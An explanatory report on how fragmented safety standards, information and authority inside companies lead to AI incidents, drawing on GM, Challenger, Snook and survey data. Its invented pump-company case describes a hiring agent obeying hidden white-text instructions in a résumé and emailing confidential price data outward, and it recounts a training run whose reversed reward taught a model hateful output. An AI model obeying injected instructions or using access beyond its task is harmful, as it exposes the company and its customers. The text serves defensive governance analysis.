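# Organizational fragmentation and AI safety failures inside companies

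## What does it mean for AI safety to be fragmented inside a company?

Organizational fragmentation means that safety standards, information or authority are divided among parts of one company without reliable links between them. It matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, because large companies seldom build, buy or run all their AI in one place. For example, a bank's fraud department may train its own models while its call centers use a vendor's chatbot and its programmers use AI to write much of their code. Even if each group takes reasonable care with its own system, the bank can still miss a danger that involves more than one group.

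Every company of any size divides up its safety work, which is not a problem in itself. The work becomes fragmented when the groups doing it are not connected by rules that apply to all of them, a channel for passing warnings from one group to another, and a person who can decide for all of them.

The groups are usually business units, meaning parts of a company with their own managers, budget and some freedom to choose their tools. Some of the companies are frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through its DeepMind division. Far more are deployers, which are organizations that use an AI system, whether or not they built it. A hospital that uses a purchased transcription tool is a deployer, and so is a frontier lab whose engineers write code with the lab's own model.

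An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a safety or security rule. The owner of a system or an incident is the named person or team with both the duty to act on it and the authority to do so. A manager listed beside a system in a spreadsheet is not its owner if they cannot switch it off, and neither is an administrator who can switch it off but has no duty to watch it.

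Standards are fragmented when units apply different rules to similar risks. Information is fragmented when one unit has information that another needs but never receives. Authority is fragmented when nobody can act on a danger, or when several people can act but none of them is required to.

### An invented company with three agents

A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial pumps has 6,000 employees and a one-page AI policy, which requires a person to check any AI action that carries "significant risk". Within a few months, three business units each adopt an AI agent. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. Sales switches on an agent that came with its customer database. The agent reads enquiries, drafts quotes and saves a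 summary of each customer's prices on the company's shared drive. Hiring subscribes to an agent that sorts applications and emails candidates. Engineering installs one that writes and tests code.

The three units interpret "significant risk" in the company's policy differently, so each applies its own standard. Sales takes it to mean a quote above $50,000. Hiring worries about discrimination claims, so it has a recruiter check every rejection but sends all other emails without review. Engineering requires approval before its agent sends anything outside the company.

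In March an engineer discovers that the coding agent follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Security specialists call this weakness indirect prompt injection. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI systems that hold their own accounts and permissions, describes it as hostile text in a document, email or web page that manipulates an agent without direct contact from the attacker. The engineering team restricts its own agent and files a note in its own bug tracker. The hiring team's agent reads documents from strangers all day, but nobody in hiring can open that tracker or has any reason to ask.

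In May an applicant submits a résumé that contains a few lines of white text on a white background. The hiring agent processes them, searches the shared drive, and emails the customer price summaries to an outside address. Its account can open the drive, although most recruiters' accounts cannot. A security analyst notices the traffic the same evening but has no authority to shut down a tool that hiring pays for. Hiring's manager assumes that software faults belong to the IT department, and IT has never heard of the agent, so the agent keeps sending files for four days.

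If hiring had used engineering's approval rule, a recruiter would have seen the first email before it was sent. If hiring had received engineering's note, it could have restricted its agent in March. Neither the rule nor the note would have helped the analyst, who knew enough to act by the first evening but didn't have the power to. Sales' data leaked even though sales had broken none of its own rules.

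The hiring agent is also a case of shadow AI, which is AI used for work without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for overseeing it. People usually associate the term with an employee using a private chatbot account, but it can also apply to a whole department with a paid contract. A sanctioned tool, by contrast, is one the company has approved for stated uses.

Several parts of the example follow *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for a software layer to govern a company's AI. Its scenario is a customer-support agent that may retrieve an outdated policy, use wider permissions than the employee it serves, skip an approval step and leave logs too poor to reconstruct events. All of those capabilities exist today, but unapproved agents may be less common than unapproved chatbots. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian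 communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. The leaders reported a great deal of casual chatbot use but no hidden agents. These organizations were heavily regulated, and leaders can report only what they can see, so the finding doesn't establish that hidden agents are rare in other industries.

The underlying conditions are better documented. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long assessment of a multinational with more than 50 business units. A team from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH began the assessment in June 2024. Each unit had its own data infrastructure and made its own decisions about AI. Head office had issued a charter of principles for all units but was still developing ways to check compliance. Some units tested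 their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Units might handle an incident internally without sharing any lessons with the rest of the group, and high-risk projects often had no single escalation path (an agreed route for sending a problem up to someone who can decide).

All three kinds of fragmentation appear in that description. The team worked from interviews, written answers and documents, without access to code or system data, and it did not measure harm. The study is therefore good evidence that these conditions can occur together in a real company, but it does not show how often they lead to an incident. *Field Report*, drawn from a discussion among data and AI executives, reports that 18 percent of organizations have not clearly defined ownership. That figure is a rough indication at best, since members of such a group are unlikely to be typical.

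### Central, local and federated control

Companies have argued for decades over who should make decisions about technology. Under centralized control, one body decides for the whole company. Under decentralized control, each unit decides for itself. Under federated control, each unit makes its own decisions but must follow a minimum set of shared rules.

The scheme comes from research on the governance of information technology. In *Centralization and Decentralization Decisions*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2020) reworked Sambamurthy and Zmud's well-known 1999 study of eight large companies. The scheme classifies companies by who makes decisions about infrastructure (including technical standards), everyday use and budgets, and individual projects. In one of the eight companies, the corporate IT department made all these decisions. In three, divisions or line managers made them all. The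 other four were "federal" (the older word for federated), meaning that corporate IT controlled the infrastructure and divisions or line managers decided how to use it.

Centralizing IT brings economies of scale and tighter control over standards, while decentralizing it lets a unit fit technology to its needs and respond faster. Walton College of Business' *Who Should Control Your IT Systems?*, a summary of research by Mary Lacity and colleagues, describes organizations shifting back and forth between the two as technologies change.

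Decentralization is different from fragmentation. A decentralized company whose units promptly report incidents to one another may be less fragmented than a centralized one whose head office writes rules without learning how people use the tools. The pump company could adopt federated control, in which hiring would still choose its own software, but the company would have a common rule on outgoing messages, a way for engineering's discovery to reach the other units, and one person with the right to stop any agent.

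### Why AI spreads through units so easily

Central IT departments have lost control of technology before. Mainframes in the 1960s needed specialist operators and a lot of maintenance, so computing stayed in one department. Brookings' *Idea to retire*, a commentary that argues for centralizing again, traces decentralization to the desktop computer of 1981, which business units found familiar and could afford to buy for themselves. Decentralization had peaked by the mid-1990s.

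AI takes less effort to adopt than earlier general-purpose technologies, which required a company to invest in hardware and training, because a worker can open a free or cheap AI service in a web browser. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees in Germany. Only around a third of the AI users among them said that their employer had introduced their main AI tool. An employer may know about and approve of a tool it did not introduce, so the remaining tools are not necessarily all shadow AI. But because the employer did not introduce them, it had no natural occasion to ask questions before use began.

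Vendors also add AI to products that a company already owns. People interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues described vendors "turning [features] on" inside approved software with no prior risk assessment. Many companies check software when they buy it, so a feature added in an update two years into a contract arrives after that check. Employees can then use an approved product, with data they have permission to see, in a way that nobody has assessed, which makes it hard to say whether they have broken a rule.

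Agents add a different difficulty because they act across systems. Any damage from a department's spreadsheet or planning program was mostly limited to that department's own work. An agent with an email account and access to a shared drive can expose the data of units that had no part in choosing it, as the pump company's sales staff found out. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. *AGL-1* warns that a company may not consistently know which systems it has, what data they can reach or which policies apply to them.

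Large companies now commonly use AI in several business functions. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 56 percent said their organizations used AI in three or more functions, up from 51 percent a year earlier. About a third of respondents worked for organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, so the survey is less informative about small firms. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, reports narrower use, with most firms that have adopted AI using it in three functions or fewer, most commonly in sales and marketing. Fragmentation is unlikely to be the main safety problem at a firm with twelve employees and one AI tool.

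### Telling fragmentation from other causes

The leak at the pump company could have happened for other reasons. If engineering's warning had reached hiring, but the only administrator there had 200 other tickets and never got to it, the cause would have been understaffing. If hiring's manager had read the warning and had the power to pause the agent, but kept it running to fill 80 vacancies by the end of the quarter, the problem would have been incentives, and a better channel between the units would not have prevented the leak.

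The weakness might also have been in the vendor's product, under a contract that left unclear whether the vendor or the pump company had to watch for such attacks. The gap would then be between companies. *Who Governs the Machine?* lists this as a separate risk, in which accountability is ambiguous or disputed between organizations because several parties share the same AI services. Contracts and law can address this risk, but reorganizing the pump company probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

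In practice, fragmentation is usually mixed with other problems, such as a lack of skills, resources or incentives. In the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, the quality of documentation varied with each team's expertise and resources as well as with how it interpreted the charter. They add that fast-moving product teams without incentives or internal checks may put quick deployment ahead of safety. A unit that runs no fairness tests may not have understood that it should, or it may have nobody who knows how. Fragmentation can also cause understaffing, as when three units could easily afford a specialist together but are each too small to employ one.

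Fragmentation therefore counts as the cause of an incident only when three conditions hold, however complicated the company's organization chart is. First, some part of the company had, at the time, the rule, knowledge or power that would have prevented the failure or cut it short. Second, this didn't reach the people who needed it because there was no dependable link to them, not because they received it and did nothing. Third, it is plausible that such a link would have prevented the incident or reduced its harm, even with the same staff, budget and targets.

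The best evidence on the first two points is dated records showing who received which message, whose account could open which file, who had the right to stop the system, and when that person heard about the problem. In the pump company's case, the entry in engineering's tracker, made two months before the leak, would be important evidence. If the tracker had no such entry because no one in the company knew about hidden instructions, the problem would be ignorance rather than fragmentation. Investigators also need to guard against hindsight. After almost any accident, someone turns out to have written a relevant note, but it may have been one of 500 that month, most of them unimportant. Sending all 500 to the hiring team might not have helped.

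A single case can rarely establish the third point, what would have happened otherwise, but comparisons can do more. One model is a study by Denford and colleagues of US state governments, which have similar basic structures but run technology in very different ways. They used 45 states' answers to a 2005 survey to score how far each state had concentrated twelve responsibilities in its chief information officer, then compared the scores with a 2006 ranking of the states' use of digital technology. An earlier study by the same researchers, which Brookings describes, had found better performance where the chief information officer's office controlled strategy and IT personnel.

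Performance is different from safety, and a well-run state might both centralize its technology and rank highly without one causing the other. A similar test for AI would compare incident rates across units or companies that have similar staffing, incentives and systems in use but differ in how well their parts are linked. It would also have to allow for detection, because a well-linked company will probably detect and record more of its incidents and so may look worse in the data than a fragmented one.

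## Why would splitting work among units make accidents more likely?

Most explanations of how divided organizations cause accidents come from cases in which competent people were doing roughly what their jobs required. Writers disagree about what is lost between the units. Some say responsibility, others say information or a common way of working, and the computer scientist Melvin Conway pointed to the design of the product itself. A recall by the carmaker General Motors (GM) is documented in enough detail to test several of these ideas.

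### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 GM recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related cars because a heavy key chain or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM linked 13 deaths to the fault that year, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade.

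GM's trouble with the Cobalt began when a single engineer approved an ignition switch far below the company's specification. Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the people investigating the car did not learn of that approval until 2013. Engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall, but they did not treat this as a safety problem because those who looked into it in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags. So they argued in one committee after another about whether a fix was worth its cost. In 2006 the same engineer authorized a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Later investigators therefore believed every car had the same switch, and could not work out why the accident data changed sharply around the 2008 model year.

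GM had a review committee that should have caught the link to the airbags. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) says the committee included engineers from across the vehicle's systems, who were there to recognize when a problem in one part affected another. In March 2005 the committee saw a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The switch went through an "astonishing number of committees", according to a passage quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from an association of former US attorneys. People outside GM diagnosed the problem better than its employees had. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Wisconsin state trooper who did so while investigating a fatal crash in 2006. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer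 took two switches apart and compared them.

The years before 2011 fit the definition of a fragmentation failure fairly well. One engineer knew that the switch had changed, and GM's databases held information that linked it to the airbags, but neither reached the investigators in a form they used. Fragmentation is a poor explanation for the later years, because by 2011 GM staff knew that airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be to blame, and outside lawyers had warned the company about punitive damages. The recall still took three more years. Part of the delay came from the engineer, who told GM's safety investigators that he had never changed the switch, and they would have received the same false answer even with better communication between departments.

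Cost and fear also contributed to the delay. MPR News reports that the committees rejected fixes as too costly. At a June 2014 House hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the chairman read a passage about an employee who was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accuses Valukas's report of omitting evidence that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect. If the group is right, missing knowledge explains less of the delay and unwillingness to act explains more.

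### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in an essay about government. Thompson (2004) argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* that because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

This problem of assigning blame after the event also makes accidents more likely by weakening incentives, a link Thompson (2017) makes explicit in *Designing Responsibility*. If an organization punishes people who could not have prevented an outcome, or excuses everyone equally, its members have less reason to act responsibly. Each person contributes a little to a risky product and expects no particular consequence from their own share, so they have less motive to check the work or object to it. A fault that any one of them could have stopped then gets past all of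 them. At the House hearing, members of Congress read out the report's descriptions of two gestures GM employees had for this behavior, the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people, and the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability for software. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum as a co-author, revisit it for machine learning. They explain that the original worry was that nobody would answer for a harm, either because people were unsure who had caused it or because they preferred to avoid the question. They expect machine learning to make both more common, but their argument is conceptual and they don't measure by how much.

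Thompson thinks individuals can still be responsible when many people contribute to a harm. If the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cleared one person, it would clear all the others too, leaving nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. But Thompson accepts that individual faults are often tiny compared with the harm, so he proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organization. These overseers would watch for structural defects and either fix them or recommend changes, and they would be responsible if they later failed to do so. They would need to be independent of the people they oversee but also know a great deal about them, and Thompson admits that these two requirements are in tension. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, announced something similar in 2014: a vice president for global vehicle safety, 35 additional safety investigators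 and a senior lawyer to speed up information sharing.

### Structural secrecy

A person who fully accepts responsibility can still lack the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Structural secrecy occurs when an organization's structure keeps its members from knowing what other members know, even if no one is hiding anything.

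The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, warned that cold could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints between booster segments. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

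Vaughan's chapter *System Effects*, on the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, explains that every flight produced anomalies on many parts, so damaged O-rings did not stand out before the Challenger launch as the warning they later seemed to be. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of abnormal results the normalization of deviance. The familiar reading, by contrast, is that managers understood the danger and gambled on it to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* uses the launch decision to challenge models in which people in organizations deliberately weigh the costs of misconduct, and looks instead at how their place in the structure shapes what they perceive.

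Dividing work among units encourages that acceptance, because specialists in one group cannot easily judge another group's evidence. Each level of management also passes a shorter summary upward, with fewer of the doubts in it. Anomalies reach decision-makers one at a time, each with its own explanation, so hardly anyone sees the whole series. The next anomaly then looks like the ones the organization has already accepted. Encouraging staff to raise concerns is not always enough, according to Psych Safety, a website on speaking up at work. Thiokol's engineers did raise theirs, but the relevant information never came together in one place.

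Communication between units failed only in part before the Challenger launch. The engineers' objection reached managers at Thiokol and at the NASA center that oversaw the boosters, who went ahead anyway, but it did not reach the more senior NASA officials who gave final approval. A rule that sent any engineering objection to those officials might have stopped the launch, though they could also have accepted the same reassurances as the managers below them.

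### Practical drift

Written procedures are supposed to coordinate separate units when information does not flow freely between them. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational scholar, used an accident over northern Iraq to explain how such procedures stop working. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. A US radar plane was controlling the airspace at the time.

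The rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. In practice, the Black Hawk helicopters often entered first. They also kept using a transponder code meant for flights outside the zone and stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. None of this had caused trouble before. The fighter pilots, who believed they were the first aircraft in the zone that day, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The controllers on the radar plane had spoken to the helicopters earlier that morning but did not warn the fighters.

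Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the process behind this. Planners write rules for the rare day when every unit depends closely on the others. On ordinary days the units hardly interact, so the rules seem clumsy, and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adaptations save effort, do no visible harm, and soon become the unit's normal practice. When the units later do depend closely on one another, each acts on the belief that the others still follow the written rules.

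Units can drift without being careless, and an audit of any one of them might find its habits sensible. This makes drift hard to detect from inside a unit. It also means that even if a company has the same written standards everywhere, its units may follow quite different standards in practice. Snook's evidence is a detailed reconstruction of one accident, so it shows how drift can kill people but gives little indication of how often drift is harmless or even improves on a bad rule.

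### Conway's law

Dividing work among units can also affect the product's design. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Two parts of a system can work together only if the groups that designed them communicated and agreed on an interface, meaning the rules by which the parts connect. A diagram of the system will therefore resemble a diagram of who talks to whom. One of Conway's examples is a firm that put five people on one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) and three on another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

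Every way of dividing up the work therefore rules out some designs in advance, because the people who would have to cooperate on them have no path to do so. A safeguard that has to span two units, such as the pump company's missing rule on outgoing messages, is the kind of design that gets ruled out. Among *n* units there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 190 for 20 units and 1,225 for 50. No company can maintain that many working relationships, so it has to choose among them before it knows where the dangerous interactions are.

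Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a note that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as a negotiation between groups. A more practical objection is that in a good design each group can decide on the internals of its own part in relative isolation, a view that *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, attributes to the software engineer David Parnas. Dividing up the work is then safe, provided that the interfaces capture everything that matters to other groups. That condition failed with the GM switch, because the force needed to turn the key looks like an internal detail of the switch but determined whether the airbags worked.

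### Perrow's dilemma

Putting one body in charge may not always solve the problems that arise when divided units lose responsibility, information and common practice. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason for this doubt in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which classifies hazardous systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a small fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

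Central control suits tightly coupled systems, where there is no time to deliberate and everyone must carry out a prepared response. A complex system works better with local discretion, because the people nearest the equipment have to interpret events that nobody planned for. Some systems, such as nuclear power plants, are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought that an organization could not be centralized and decentralized at once, so serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen eventually. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes an example from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A maintenance tag hung over an indicator light, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed.

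A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with field studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. By Perrow's criteria, these "high-reliability organizations" should have had serious accidents far more often than they did. The researchers found that the organizations switched between forms of control. On a carrier, officers gave orders through a strict hierarchy in routine periods, but when many planes were landing, authority passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. Long training gave everyone the same assumptions, so decisions people made separately tended to be compatible. The organizations also had backups for crucial tasks and studied small errors closely.

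Political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a string of near-accidents, even though the military's discipline, funding and obvious reason to avoid mistakes should have made it a strong example of high reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba when a training tape was running as a satellite came over the horizon. The unit that usually told them about passing satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis.

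Sagan objected to most of the supposed remedies. Backups add complexity, and people take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Strong group loyalty can encourage units to cover up errors. Organizations also learn less than they should, because people who report an incident may be blamed for it. The psychologist Cristina Banks gave a similar warning about AI at a 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), when she said that rewarding workers for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents.

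The dispute remains unsettled, partly because both sides can explain the same facts. Ten years without a disaster may mean that an organization is reliable or that it has been lucky, and a near-accident may show that the safeguards held or that they nearly failed. The most useful finding for a company is probably that different units can hold the power to stop a system and the power to diagnose it. At the pump company, the security analyst could have been allowed to halt any agent immediately while the hiring team, which knew the software, worked out what had gone wrong.

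### Twenty units and one control

Suppose a company has 20 units, and each builds its own control to stop its AI agent from sending out confidential files. If each control works with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 work is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one fails is therefore about 64 percent.

Now suppose the company replaces the units' separate controls with one shared control that also fails 5 percent of the time. When it fails, it fails in all 20 units at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems because they share a component or rule. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, for example, one faulty security update crashed millions of computers.

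Both arrangements have the same expected number of exposed units, 20 × 0.05 = 1. They differ in how much the failures cluster, so the better choice depends on how many units must be exposed before serious harm follows.

| Exposed units needed for serious harm | Chance with 20 separate controls | Chance with one shared control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 64% | 5% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 5% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 5% |
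| 4 or more | 1.6% | 5% |
| All 20 | Practically zero | 5% |

If every agent can reach the same customer database, one gap is enough to lose the data, so a shared control is much safer than separate ones. Each separate control would have to work about 99.7 percent of the time to match it. Separate controls are safer if each agent can reach only its own unit's files and the company can survive losing three units' files but not four.

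Assuming equal reliability favors the separate controls, since a central team can often afford specialists that a small unit cannot. Raising the shared control's reliability to 99 percent cuts the expected number of exposed units from one to 0.2. With equal reliability, if the central team repairs a failure in three days and the separate units take 30, the shared control leaves an average of three unit-days of exposure, compared with 30 for the separate controls. The separate controls leave less exposure if the central team is slower, perhaps because it has to test each repair against 20 different systems.

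Using both layers looks even better. If a file can escape only when both the shared control and the unit's own control fail, and the two fail independently, the chance of at least one exposed unit falls to about 3 percent. But Sagan's objection to backups applies here. A unit that trusts the central control may neglect its own, which would leave only one working layer.

### What carries over to AI

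The problem of many hands and structural secrecy both arise from how people ordinarily behave in organizations, so there is little reason to expect AI companies to avoid them. The multinational in the Stanford and LVMH study already had the conditions for structural secrecy because its units could handle incidents without passing on the lessons. An AI model might help by reading every unit's incident log and matching a warning in one with a risk in another. But people might not act on the match, since GM's staff did not use information that was already in the company's databases.

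Snook's theory needs more adjustment to apply to AI. Drift in northern Iraq happened because practice changed while the rules did not. With AI, a vendor can change the tool while both the rule and the practice stay the same, so a unit could follow its procedure exactly and still become unsafe. Conway's law has a similar gap. It covers connections that groups agree to build, but an agent with wide permissions can connect systems whose owners have never spoken, as the pump company's hiring agent did. Extending the two theories to cover these cases seems plausible but is untested.

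Perrow's categories depend on how a company uses the system. A chatbot that drafts letters for a person to read is loosely coupled, while an agent that sends them itself is more tightly coupled. *Organizational Risks* describes an accident at OpenAI in which researchers cleaning up code reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. The model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run. The accident did not require work to be split among units. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that deep learning systems are less well understood than nuclear reactors and have less reliable parts, and they advise organizations to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

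The arithmetic assumes that controls fail independently, which looks like its weakest assumption for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. The same can happen inside a company whose units write their own rules but all rent the same model. Suppose that a flaw in that model has a 1 percent chance of defeating all 20 controls at once, and that independent faults bring each control's total failure rate to the same 5 percent as before. The chance of at least one gap is still about 57 percent, and the company could now also lose all 20 controls at once. These percentages are illustrative, and a company would need to replace them with figures from its own failure records.

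The lessons from high-reliability organizations may apply least well to AI companies. At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of the research organization Battelle suggested adapting approaches from nuclear safety to AI, but the Berkeley researchers studied organizations with long training and fairly stable equipment. A carrier crew can rehearse the same landing thousands of times, while a company that replaces its model twice a year keeps changing the system its staff have learned to monitor.

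## How do safety standards come to differ within one company?

The military units in northern Iraq started with one set of detailed rules and drifted away from it, whereas the business units of the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues assessed started with much less guidance. Head office's charter named principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, and each unit had to work out what these meant for its own AI systems. The paper does not name the company, whose units operate in retail, hospitality and other industries. Five of the paper's nine authors worked for LVMH and the other four for Stanford.

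### The assessment and its four patterns

The project ran from June 2024 to May 2025 and covered only systems the company had developed itself. Company staff chose which systems to assess, favoring those that were heavily used or high-risk, such as those that recommend products, forecast sales or select audiences for marketing. For each system, the team asked about nine aspects of "responsible AI", the usual corporate name for work to make AI fair, safe and accountable. They interviewed legal, data and product staff, and compared the answers with workflow documents and a standard form describing each model. Midway through, they began asking for written answers before the interviews so that more people could take part.

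The team describes four patterns, the first being that each unit interpreted head office's charter according to its own priorities, experience with AI and view of the risks. The charter's influence on a unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone there championed responsible AI. Head office had a limited view of the risks building up across the group.

The second pattern was that principles often did not become procedures. Teams struggled to work out what the charter required in their own case, and when they asked which measurements mattered for a particular use, they often got no clear answer. A lack of tools was not the main obstacle, because head office had developed some for explaining models, testing fairness and measuring environmental impact. A unit that tested only performance might have had a fairness tool available and not known whether it was supposed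 to use it.

Practice also varied by region and function. Countries have different expectations about what companies should disclose and how they should obtain consent, and the company did not consistently adjust its customer-facing systems to local norms. Marketing, forecasting and customer service teams often worked from different assumptions about how much risk was acceptable.

The last pattern was inconsistent accountability. Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff each handled part of the oversight, often in different units, so one team rarely had full responsibility for spotting and reducing a risk. Practice seemed more consistent where the company had defined who was responsible for documentation, review or monitoring. This suggests that defining roles may help, though well-run units may also be more likely to define them.

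### A binding charter that nobody checks

The charter bound every unit, but each unit was responsible for building its own means of complying. Head office had no finished way to check compliance, so each unit in effect wrote its own detailed rules, applied them and judged the results.

Suppose a charter requires recommendation systems to be "fair". One unit takes this to mean that the system should work equally well for men and women, and tests for this. Another takes it to mean that the system should not use a customer's sex, so it deletes that column from the data and tests nothing. Both can report in good faith that they comply. The second unit's safeguard is weak, because past purchases may reveal a customer's sex almost as well as the deleted column. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes practitioners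 who made this mistake when trying to remove bias.

Sociologists call a gap between an organization's formal policies and what it actually does "decoupling". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms: either the policy has little to do with daily practice, or people carry it out but it does little to achieve its purpose, as with the deleted column. A central check would probably catch the first form more easily than the second. An inspector who asked only whether each unit had a fairness procedure would pass both units in the example.

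Some of the variation at the multinational involved shared technology. More than half of the AI systems its units used were co-developed at group level, so units could apply different safeguards to much the same system. Purchased systems might add further variation, but the assessment did not cover them.

The study has other limits. It covers one company, and the paper does not report how many people the team interviewed. Without code or system data, the team could not test whether units that described careful practices actually had safer models. The authors from LVMH had an interest in how the work turned out, although the findings are hardly flattering. The team presented the project to staff as a learning exercise because people who expect an audit tend to become defensive. This may have made the answers franker, but they remain unverified.

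### EY's figures on unapproved projects

A poll from the accounting and consulting firm EY suggests that weak central checks are common in large technology companies. EY (2026) reported that 52 percent of "department-level AI initiatives" were operating without formal approval or oversight. Atomik Research ran the poll online for EY's US firm between January 30 and February 17, 2026. The 500 respondents were directors or more senior leaders at US technology businesses with at least 5,000 employees.

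The 52 percent is hard to interpret because EY's release does not give the wording of the question. It may be the average of the executives' estimates for their own companies. If so, the stated margin of error of 4 percentage points covers sampling error but not errors in those estimates, and a vice president would have trouble counting projects for which teams never sought approval. The release also does not define "initiative," so a marketing team's two-week trial of a chatbot might count the same as a new system for screening job applicants.

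EY has a commercial interest in the subject too, because it sells help with AI controls and accountability, which it advertises on its page *Know Your AI* (2023). A figure that alarms executives is good for EY's business, though that doesn't make the number wrong.

In the same poll, 70 percent of respondents said their companies used a centralized model to manage AI approvals and guardrails. Suppose that the 52 percent of initiatives without approval or oversight is an average across companies, and that no initiative had approval at the 30 percent of companies without a centralized model. Those companies would account for 30 of the 52 points. The other 22 points would have to come from the companies with a centralized model, so at least 31 percent of their initiatives (22 divided by 70) would lack approval or oversight. If this reading of the figures is right, many projects never go through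 the central process that is supposed to approve them.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported similar evidence from an earlier EY survey of other companies. Two-thirds of them let employees build or deploy AI agents independently in some form, but only 60 percent of those had formal, organization-wide policies for it. Roughly a quarter of all the companies surveyed therefore allowed the practice without such a policy.

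By September 2026 nearly every large company seemed to have an AI policy. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarizes EY's poll of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98 percent of whom said their company had a formal AI governance policy. Yet 47 percent knew that their company had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the same result. Skipping a known rule to meet a deadline is mainly an incentive problem, but it can also make standards uneven within a company, since a rushed team may ignore a policy that a team with more time follows.

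### What responsible-AI staff have reported since 2020

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in industry. The interviews help explain how such differences arise. Participants most commonly described a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and misaligned incentives in companies that acted only under outside pressure. Organization-wide frameworks and measurements existed in some places but were not yet widespread.

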